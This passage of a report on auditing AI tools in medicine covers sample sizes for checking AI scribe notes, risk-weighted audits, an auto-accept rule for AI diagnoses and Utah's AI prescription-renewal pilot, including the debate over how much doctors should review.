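(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 50 notes contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 6%, but if 300 contain none, it is probably below 1%.

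Physicians at Davis gave the full quality score to all 26 of the ear, nose and throat drafts they assessed. By the rule of three, more than one in ten of that specialty's drafts could still have had an error that mattered. The four drafts from obstetrics and gynaecology were too few to show anything useful. A pilot with a reassuring overall result may therefore provide very little evidence about some of the specialties in it.

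These calculations assume that the auditor finds every error in the notes they check. If the auditor finds only half, the hospital needs about twice as many checks, so finding an error that occurs in 1 in 1,000 notes takes nearly 6,000 checks and 1,000 hours. The hospital should therefore also test its auditors by planting a few known errors among the notes they audit.

The formula also assumes the outputs are independent. Fifty notes from one clinician, or from one day when the microphone was faulty, provide less information than 50 notes from 50 clinicians. Auditors should draw the sample from the full list of signed notes, spread it over the month, and not let clinicians choose which notes to submit.

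The auditor also needs something to compare the notes with, but Kaiser doesn't keep the recordings, and some other organisations delete them after a set period. If a hospital deletes recordings after a week and draws its sample at the end of the month, most of that month's recordings will be gone. It could instead draw the sample daily and, with the patients' consent and the approval of its privacy staff, keep those recordings until the audit is done.

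### Choosing which outputs to audit

When auditors check a simple random sample, they spend most of their time on routine outputs, because most outputs are routine. To avoid this, the hospital can use a stratified sample, dividing its outputs into groups, called strata, and taking a random sample from each. In a risk-weighted sample, it checks a larger share of the outputs in groups where errors are more likely or would do more harm.

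Suppose a hospital has 5,000 signed notes a month and ten hours for audits, enough for 60 notes at ten minutes each. In 500 of the notes, the clinician started a drug or changed a dose. Assume that 6% of those have a serious error, compared with 0.5% of the other 4,500.

| Sample | Notes with a drug change | Other notes | Expected number of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 6 | 54 | 0.6 |
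| Risk-weighted | 40 | 20 | 2.5 |

The risk-weighted audit finds about four times as many errors in the same ten hours, so it gives the hospital more examples to show clinicians and the vendor. But the hospital can't simply divide the errors by 60 to get the overall rate. If auditors find two errors in the 40 notes with a drug change and none in the other 20, that division gives 3.3%. To correct for the uneven sample, the hospital multiplies each group's error rate by its share of all notes:

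overall error rate = (10% × 5%) + (90% × 0%) = 0.5%

The true rate in this example is about 1%, so 0.5% is much closer than 3.3%. The 0.5% estimate is still uncertain, because finding no errors in 20 notes is consistent with a rate of up to about 14% in the largest group. After a year of such audits, the hospital would have checked 240 of the other notes, and finding no errors in them would lower that limit to a little over 1%.

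A hospital can choose groups to audit by specialty, language, vendor or type of output, as long as it decides before looking at the results. Notes that clinicians signed without edits are another useful group. If an automated checker screens the notes first, one group should be notes it didn't flag, to show what it misses.

U.S. laboratories that screen for cervical cancer must audit in a similar way. The federal regulation on cytology, 42 CFR 493.1274, requires them to re-examine slides from at least 10% of the cases their screeners read as negative. The sample must include both randomly chosen cases and cases from patients at above-average risk of developing cervical cancer. Laboratories must finish this review before reporting the sampled patients' results, so it can also prevent harm to those patients.

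The 10% sample required by the American rule misses most errors, though including high-risk patients should help. British laboratories preferred a quick look at every negative slide for this reason. But the American rule gives the laboratory evidence about each screener's accuracy, which supervisors must use when they set the maximum number of slides that a screener may read.

A clinic could use its audits in the same way. If a clinician's signed notes contained many serious errors, the clinic could give that clinician fewer appointments or more review time instead of another reminder to be careful. The 10% figure is harder to apply to AI-written notes. For the hospital with 5,000 notes a month, auditing 10% at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, and no comparable regulation sets a share for these notes. The sample size needed depends mainly on how rare an error the hospital wants to find,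 so a hospital with 50,000 notes doesn't need ten times as many audits as one with 5,000 to measure its overall error rate equally well.

### When to check more

A small routine audit is safe only if the hospital checks more when something changes, most obviously when the software is updated. Stanford can rerun its reference datasets because it controls which model it uses. A hospital that buys an AI scribe may not know that the vendor has changed the model, so its contract should require notice of changes. The hospital could also keep a set of simulated visits with agreed correct notes, and test each new version on them before clinicians use it.

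The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommends that hospitals record which model version and settings produced each note. With that record, auditors who notice more errors in June can check whether the increase began with an update in May.

A new specialty also needs its own short pilot, because results from one specialty may not apply to another. Three-quarters of the Davis physicians worked in family or internal medicine, and the only endocrinologist assessed no drafts. Kaiser gave each specialty its own pilot findings so that each could decide how to use the scribe. By the rule of three, 60 notes without a serious error would suggest that fewer than 5% of the new specialty's notes have one, so 60 is a reasonable minimum to check before reducing checks to the routine level.

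Published thresholds for other triggers are scarce. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* suggests several for scribes:

| Signal | Level that should trigger action | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a signed note that could cause moderate or severe harm | One | Review safety and find the cause |
| Gap in transcription error rates between groups of speakers, such as by race, age or accent | More than 10 percentage points | Fix the problem and retest |
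| Gap in transcription error rates by gender, dialect or accent | More than 15 percentage points | Stop expanding to the affected groups and fix the problem |
| Missed high-risk drug, allergy, diagnosis or follow-up instruction | One | Escalate |

CHAI says that its values are reference points and that each organisation should set its own from local results. This caution is justified. The framework applies two different limits to accents, so a 12-point gap between accents would breach one but not the other. CHAI also advises that drafts should have well below 3.0 moderate-to-severe errors per case before launch, a figure from a study of simulated visits. The Davis physicians reported about 0.17 errors per draft with a risk rating of 3 or more, counting each kind of error once. Some of the difference probably comes from stricter counting in the simulation. But a hospital with Davis's results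 could see its error rate rise tenfold and still be below 3.0, so a limit based on its own pilot would be much more useful.

The rule that one serious error triggers a review is sensible because the hospital should learn why the error got through, but it is a poor way to compare hospitals or months. If 1% of signed notes have a serious error, an audit of 50 notes has a 39% chance of triggering a review and an audit of 300 has a 95% chance, so a hospital could avoid reviews by auditing fewer notes.

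UCSF has gone further than most in choosing what to monitor. According to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring Framework*, a panel of clinicians, researchers and data specialists rated possible measures for its scribes from 1 to 9. Measures had to score at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. Yazdany, Soleimani and colleagues (2025) report in *Building Trust in AI Scribes* that the process produced 14 measures, on subjects including fairness, robustness and the effect on clinicians' work.

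The cut-off scores of 7 and 5 are used to choose measures, not to decide when a result is bad enough to act on. UCSF supplies the detailed specifications on request. According to UCSF's *IMPACC News*, it plans to replace periodic manual checks with continuous automated monitoring that has set criteria for calling in a person.

Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, presented some early results at a US National Academies workshop in April 2026. The average progress note had grown from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, or about 5%. The increase is small, but if notes kept growing, clinicians could check a smaller share of them within the same budget. She also described a visit at which she and her patient decided to stop tacrolimus, an immunosuppressant, because of serious side effects. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus," an error that measuring note length would not have detected.

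Changes in how much physicians edit drafts can be another early warning. In the 960 drafts at Davis for which the vendor supplied data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching both the share of heavily edited notes and the share with no edits. Neither share measures errors, so if either rises, reviewers should audit more of those notes. For ChatEHR, Shah and colleagues propose monitoring how often users open the source documents behind a response.

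The most direct trigger for extra checks is a rise in the audited error rate, but small audits detect it poorly. Suppose a hospital audits 50 notes a month, the usual error rate is 5%, and five errors in a month trigger extra checks. Chance alone would trigger them in about one month in ten. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the audit would miss the change in 43% of months. With 200 notes a month and a trigger of 16 errors, false alarms would fall to about 4% of months, and the audit would detect the doubling in 86% of months. A hospital that can audit only 50 notes a month could combine four months of results, but it would take longer to notice a sudden change.

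A trigger only helps if someone has time to respond to it. John Lee, an emergency physician who spoke at the same workshop, describes monitoring after launch as "dashboards no one has staff to act on" (Lee, in *AI in Clinical Practice*). He also warns that an error can spread from a note into problem lists and registries, and that the next AI summary may treat it as established history. Auditors who find a serious error may therefore need to correct several records and look for similar errors in earlier notes.

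The American cytology regulation requires a laboratory that finds a high-grade abnormality or cancer to re-examine any negative slides it still holds from the same patient from the previous five years. A hospital could similarly respond to an invented diagnosis by searching the patient's other AI-written notes for it, and to a software fault by checking notes from the same version.

This work has to come out of the verification budget. A hospital with 20 reviewer hours a month might spend ten on routine audits and reserve the other ten, enough to check another 60 notes after an update or an unexpected error. In a month with neither, reviewers could use the reserved hours to check more notes from the groups with the fewest audits so far.

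## Deciding what may pass without a human check

A hospital saves the most reviewer time when it auto-accepts outputs, which means letting them take effect with no human check beforehand. Since an audit would come too late to stop an error, the hospital needs good evidence that the outputs it accepts are rarely wrong. It can build an auto-accept rule in five steps:

1. Choose a score that ranks outputs by how likely they are to be right.
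2. Choose a cut-off, so that outputs scoring above it pass.
3. Choose the minimum accuracy that the accepted outputs must reach.
4. Test the rule on local cases with known answers.
5. Return to checking everything if the test fails.

The minimum accuracy depends on what a check costs and what a missed error costs. If the hospital can put both in dollars, letting an output pass is the cheaper choice when:

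chance of error < cost of a check ÷ (detection rate × cost of a missed error)

Suppose a check takes three minutes of a physician's time at $120 an hour, or $6, and finds half of all errors. If a missed error costs an average of $200 in extra work, the hospital can let outputs pass when fewer than 6% are wrong. If the average is $10,000 because some patients are seriously harmed, the limit falls to 0.12%. These figures are assumptions. Some outputs must be checked however accurate they are. For example, a clinic under guidance like Ontario's can't auto-accept visit notes.

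### Scoring a diagnosis by its evidence

In a preprint from West China Hospital in Chengdu, *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a complete rule of this kind for software that diagnoses patients. They used Qwen3.5-4B, a language model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. The model interviews the patient, orders tests and scans, and submits a diagnosis. The rule then determines whether the diagnosis stands or goes to a clinician.

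The score is an estimate of whether the model has collected enough evidence to make a diagnosis. The system first removes the model's reasoning and its proposed diagnosis, leaving the interview, the examination findings and the test results. It then asks the same model how sufficient this evidence is, with five possible answers from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient". The system reads the probability that the model assigns to each answer instead of having it write a reply.

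A model may favour one answer whatever the evidence, so the system also measures the probabilities for blank inputs and corrects for that preference. It then gives the five answers values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and calculates the average, weighted by the corrected probabilities:

score = 0.25*p*₂ + 0.5*p*₃ + 0.75*p*₄ + *p*₅

For example, if the corrected probabilities are 2%, 3%, 10%, 35% and 50%, the score is 0.82.

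Qiu and colleagues hide the diagnosis from the model because a plausible argument for a wrong answer might lead it to rate the evidence as good. As a result, the score can't detect a wrong conclusion drawn from good evidence.

They compared this score with three alternatives. The first, token probability, is the probability the model gave to the words of its diagnosis, which reflects how natural the wording is as well as whether the diagnosis is right. The second is a probability between 0 and 1 that the model is asked to state. The model answered 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so a cut-off meant to accept half the cases fell within a large group of identical scores. The third, five-run agreement, repeats the whole consultation five times and measures how similar the diagnoses are, which takes five times as much computing.

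### Proving the rule on local cases

Before launch, the hospital tests the rule on a calibration set of its own past cases with known diagnoses. Qiu and colleagues used 120 to 300 cases and decided in advance to accept the top-scoring half. The lowest score in that half becomes the cut-off, and after launch the system compares each new patient's score with it.

The hospital has to choose the share of cases to accept before it sees the results. If it instead searches the calibration set for the cut-off that accepts the most cases, it may pick one that did well by luck. When the researchers tried this, the rule reached its target on new cases much less often.

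The hospital then counts the errors among the accepted cases. An accuracy of 95% in a small sample could also be luck, so the protocol requires the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to reach 95%. If there are no errors among *m* accepted cases, the lower end is:

lower bound = *m* ÷ (*m* + 2.71)

The next table applies this formula to stricter targets.

| Minimum accuracy | Error-free accepted cases needed | Cases to collect if half are accepted |
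|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52 | 104 |
| 98% | 133 | 266 |
| 99% | 268 | 536 |
| 99.9% | 2,703 | 5,406 |

With a larger sample, the rule can pass despite a few errors. With 150 accepted cases, it passes with three errors and fails with four. With 60, one error lowers the bound to 92.9%, and the rule fails.

When there are no errors, the formula requires slightly too few cases. A tool with exactly 95% accuracy would have about a 7% chance, not 5%, of getting 52 cases in a row right. The calculation used earlier for audits would require 59 cases.

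If the evidence score fails the test, the hospital can test five-run agreement on the same cases. If that fails too, clinicians review every case until the hospital has a better model or agrees to let a smaller share pass unchecked. The researchers recommend the five-run method only when the patient's history and results are already in the record, because repeating a live consultation would take too long.

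### Results on common acute conditions

The main test used 551 past cases from a US hospital database, covering seven common acute conditions. Qwen3.5-4B played both the doctor and the patient, answering as the patient from the written record. It diagnosed 84.03% of cases correctly. The researchers then accepted the top-ranked half of cases under each method.

| Method | Accepted diagnoses that were right | Consultations per case |
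|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 89.82% | 1 |
| Evidence score | 98.91% | 1 |
| Five-run agreement | 98.91% | 5 |

Three of the 276 cases that passed on the evidence score were misdiagnosed (95% confidence interval for accuracy 96.85% to 99.63%). Clinicians received the other 85 of the model's 88 misdiagnoses (96.59%). Selecting cases by token probability would have let 28 misdiagnoses through. The evidence score performed as well as five-run agreement with about a fifth of the computation, since scoring a case takes less than 0.3% as long as a consultation.

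Qiu and colleagues simulated a launch by randomly splitting the cases 200 times into a calibration set of 300 and a test set of 251. The protocol allowed auto-acceptance in 198 of the splits, and in each of those at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses in the test set were correct.

The clinicians' half of the work would be difficult, because about 31% of the diagnoses sent to them were wrong and a busy clinician might accept a wrong one. The researchers therefore recommend showing clinicians only the evidence and a warning that the case is unreliable. But a clinician who can't see the diagnosis has to make one from scratch, so the software saves little or no time on those cases beyond collecting the evidence. The study measured computing time, not clinicians' time, so how much time clinicians would save is unknown.

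### Why other cases needed more review

The researchers also tried the protocol on three other groups of patients, with much less success.

| Cases | Accepted diagnoses that were right, using the evidence score | Most common result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Acute abdominal pain (599) | 96.67% | Auto-accept using five-run agreement |
| Mixed specialties (274) | 55.47% | Full review |
| Liver cancer, complete records (181) | 98.90% | Full review |
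| Liver cancer, no imaging reports (181) | 84.62% | Full review |

For abdominal pain, the accuracy was 96.67%, which was too close to 95% for the test. At that accuracy, a sample of 150 accepted cases would contain about five errors, and the test allows three. For one patient with gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, the model collected the right evidence, which scored 0.853, but diagnosed a milder gallstone problem in one of five runs. The other four runs were correct, so comparing the runs corrected the error. Five-run agreement raised the accuracy of the accepted half to 99.00%. Even so, in seven of the 200 divisions, the protocol approved a rule that then fell below 95% on the test cases.

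The mixed-specialty cases were too hard for the model, which was right in only 48% of them. In one case of brain tuberculosis, three of the five runs found a positive spinal fluid test for tuberculosis but still diagnosed something else. Repeating the consultation doesn't help when the model can't interpret the result. The accuracy of the accepted half rose to 81.02% with a larger model and to 86.13% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cloud model. Both would have missed even a 90% target.

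The liver cases with complete records failed for a different reason. Each calibration set had only 60 accepted cases, so one error was enough to require full review, and this happened in 72% of the divisions. A hospital with the same accuracy and more cases might have passed.

A hospital would still have had reason for caution, because every accepted case was the more common type of liver cancer. A simple search for cancer terms in the radiologists' reports was also as accurate as the model across all 181 cases. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions, the accuracy of the accepted half fell to 94.51%. The five runs often repeated the same wrong diagnosis because they all lacked the same evidence. In a larger group with more of the rarer cancer, accuracy was 88.33% even with complete records. A hospital therefore has to repeat the test if its mix of patients changes.

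### Using the protocol in a real hospital

The 98.91% result probably overstates how well the software would do in an emergency department. Every patient in the main test had one of seven conditions, and the researchers excluded 23 cases of pancreatic cancer because the diagnosis depended heavily on scans. A real department also sees patients with hundreds of other conditions and some with nothing seriously wrong. The simulated patient answered from a record that a clinician had organised, whereas real patients forget things and contradict themselves.

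The same small model also judged whether each diagnosis was right. On the main test, a different model agreed with 99.46% of its judgements, which makes this less of a concern. On the mixed-specialty cases, agreement was only 86–90%.

Even if the result held, a department that accepted 500 diagnoses a month would let through about five wrong ones. At the 95% minimum, it would let through 25. The target counts every error equally, so a rule could pass the test while missing a condition that can kill a patient within hours. A hospital could set a stricter limit for dangerous conditions or exclude them from auto-acceptance. Exclusion is often more realistic because, as the table of targets shows, proving 99.9% accuracy would take thousands of cases.

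### When two models agree

A hospital could also accept an output when two different models give the same answer. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this on 300 messages patients had sent to a medical website. Each model chose one of four responses: self-care, a routine appointment, clinical review within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. If the models disagreed, the message went to a human.

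The two models in each of the five pairs disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages. When they agreed, they were right only 54% to 60% of the time. Yet the best pair with human review scored 0.708, compared with 0.475 for the best single model, on a scale that averages performance over the four responses and has a maximum of 1.

That improvement assumes that the human is always right. One pair agreed on 192 messages and got about 77 of them wrong. If a human answered the other 108 correctly, 74% of messages would get the right response. If the human was right 80% of the time, the figure would fall to 67%. In either case, nobody would check the 77 wrong answers before they took effect.

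Agreement between two models was highly reliable for self-care, but when they agreed that a patient needed review within 48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Zhou and Li suggest that hospitals could study automatic acceptance for self-care, with audits, while humans continue to check urgent and emergency messages.

A mistaken self-care response could also do the most harm, because the patient may never speak to a clinician. The four leading models put none of the 26 emergencies in the self-care or routine groups. But with only 26 cases, the true rate of such mistakes could still be about 11%. The models were small and some date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The researchers set the correct answers themselves, without clinicians to confirm them.

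### Utah's rule for prescription renewals

In Utah, Doctronic's software is eventually meant to renew patients' prescriptions without a doctor's involvement beforehand. The state waived its own legal requirements to allow this, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The conditions are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose. The list of about 190 drugs includes contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, but excludes controlled substances.

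Patients first prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The software checks the national pharmacy database, and patients then answer its questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests they should have had. If the answers fit the guidelines, the software approves the renewal.

The rule relies on the drug list and a set of triggers, with no published score or cut-off. A case goes to a physician if:

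- the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the patient's answers conflict, or suggest a complication from the drug
- the case is too complex or falls outside the guidelines
- the pharmacist or the patient asks for a physician.

News reports disagree about how long physicians must check every renewal. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, gives the threshold as the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check a 10% sample in the second phase and a random sample in the third. The signed agreement differs from both accounts:

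| Phase | Patients or renewals | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later renewals | 5–10% each month, afterwards |

The threshold is therefore 250 patients in total. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the sampling rates Fierce Healthcare reports could reflect a later change, but the agreement is the better evidence.

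The difference matters because the drug list has at least nine classes, and reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would mean at least 2,250 checks before any renewal went out unreviewed. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, physicians may see only one or two renewals of a typical drug and none of some drugs.

The agreement also requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the software, but it sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase. West China's protocol would automatically stop auto-acceptance after a poor result, while officials in Utah have to decide what counts as a poor result.

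### The first five months

During the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare. The first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is generous. A second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Second physicians would probably have questioned some of the 91% that the first had accepted, if they had reviewed those too. The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the software had collected, so they could have missed a problem that the patient never mentioned.

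The software sent the other 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions and considered the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the software to approve more renewals. That would save physicians' time, but it would also change the rule under test. Doctronic should then have to show that the new version works on fresh cases.

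The published percentages come without the number of cases. Suppose there were 250, so that the software recommended 180 renewals and at least one physician approved 175 of them. Under the West China test, the lower bound would be about 94%, just short of the 95% target, so physicians would continue to review everything. Using the first physicians' 91% instead, the lower bound would be about 87%. A request for more information doesn't prove that a renewal was wrong, so this calculation may underestimate how often the software was right.

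The physicians who did the reviews work with Doctronic. The state has started an independent review, which should provide stronger evidence, particularly if its reviewers can contact patients or see their full medical records.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases in which physicians and software disagreed as posing minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

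After seven months, the programme was still in phase one, so a physician was reviewing every renewal. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it, or the state had extended the phase beyond what the agreement required.

### What 250 clean reviews would prove

Suppose physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate would probably be below 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. If the software handled 100,000 renewals a year, as many as 1,200 could still be wrong. If physicians noticed only half of the errors, the limit would double to 2.4%.

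Even a perfect result would provide almost no evidence about rare, severe harm. If one renewal in 10,000 caused a life-threatening reaction, the chance of seeing such a reaction among 250 renewals would be only 2.5%. Adding the 1,000 patients in phase two would raise that chance to about 12%, assuming one renewal each.

Results for common drugs also can't prove that the software is safe with dangerous ones. If a blood thinner made up 2% of renewals, physicians would review about five of those renewals. Finding no errors in those five would be consistent with an error rate as high as 45%. A risk-weighted sample would include more renewals of dangerous drugs.

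In phase three, physicians would check only 5–10% of renewals, so they would miss most errors. The agreement also provides for an automated checker that would review every patient interaction and might find some of the errors physicians miss.

### The dispute over doctors' involvement

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about the programme (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board called for the programme's immediate suspension and objected that the state had not consulted it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its main clinical argument is that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, and that without reassessment patients may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

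In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to express concern and urged it to press for strong safeguards, keep physicians in an oversight role and hold any use of AI to established medical standards. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that physicians review only an initial set of cases and occasional ones after that.

The state declined to suspend the programme because physicians still review each renewal in phase one, as News From The States reports. It has since set up a working group with the board. In a memo in May, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made the case for continuing:

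- **Access.** By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment.
- **Missed medicines.** Published estimates link patients not taking their medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.
- **Existing practice.** Covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. In Utah, a pharmacist can also dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

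The estimate of deaths covers every reason for not taking a medicine, including cost and side effects, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. The comparison with existing practice is more persuasive. If a busy clinician approves a renewal in seconds without opening the chart, software that asks about side effects and interactions may be an improvement. But the office acknowledges that there is little national data on how closely clinicians review renewals, so nobody knows how large any improvement would be.

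The office also acknowledges a weakness in its comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The software has neither advantage. It renews drugs for long-term conditions, where a patient's past results matter most, but the prescription database doesn't show whether a patient's kidneys are getting worse.

The two sides have different patients in mind. A patient with no doctor may run out of medicine without an AI renewal, while a patient whose doctor uses each renewal to arrange a blood test could miss the test because of one. The state could find out which situation is more common by asking patients what they would have done without the programme and checking later whether they had their tests.

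As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment. Doctronic could still renew a prescription for those who refused, and would record their reasons. This preserves access for patients without a doctor, but the software may have the least information about those who refuse.

The memo also covers liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. These limits matter more when no doctor has reviewed the decision, because a harmed patient may have no one else to hold responsible.

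The office's most practical suggestions concern individual drugs. It proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician after about 90 days. Those taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would need a recent blood test. According to the memo, the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with these requirements. But the changes would direct physicians' time to the patients most likely to need it, while someone renewing an allergy tablet might not need a physician.
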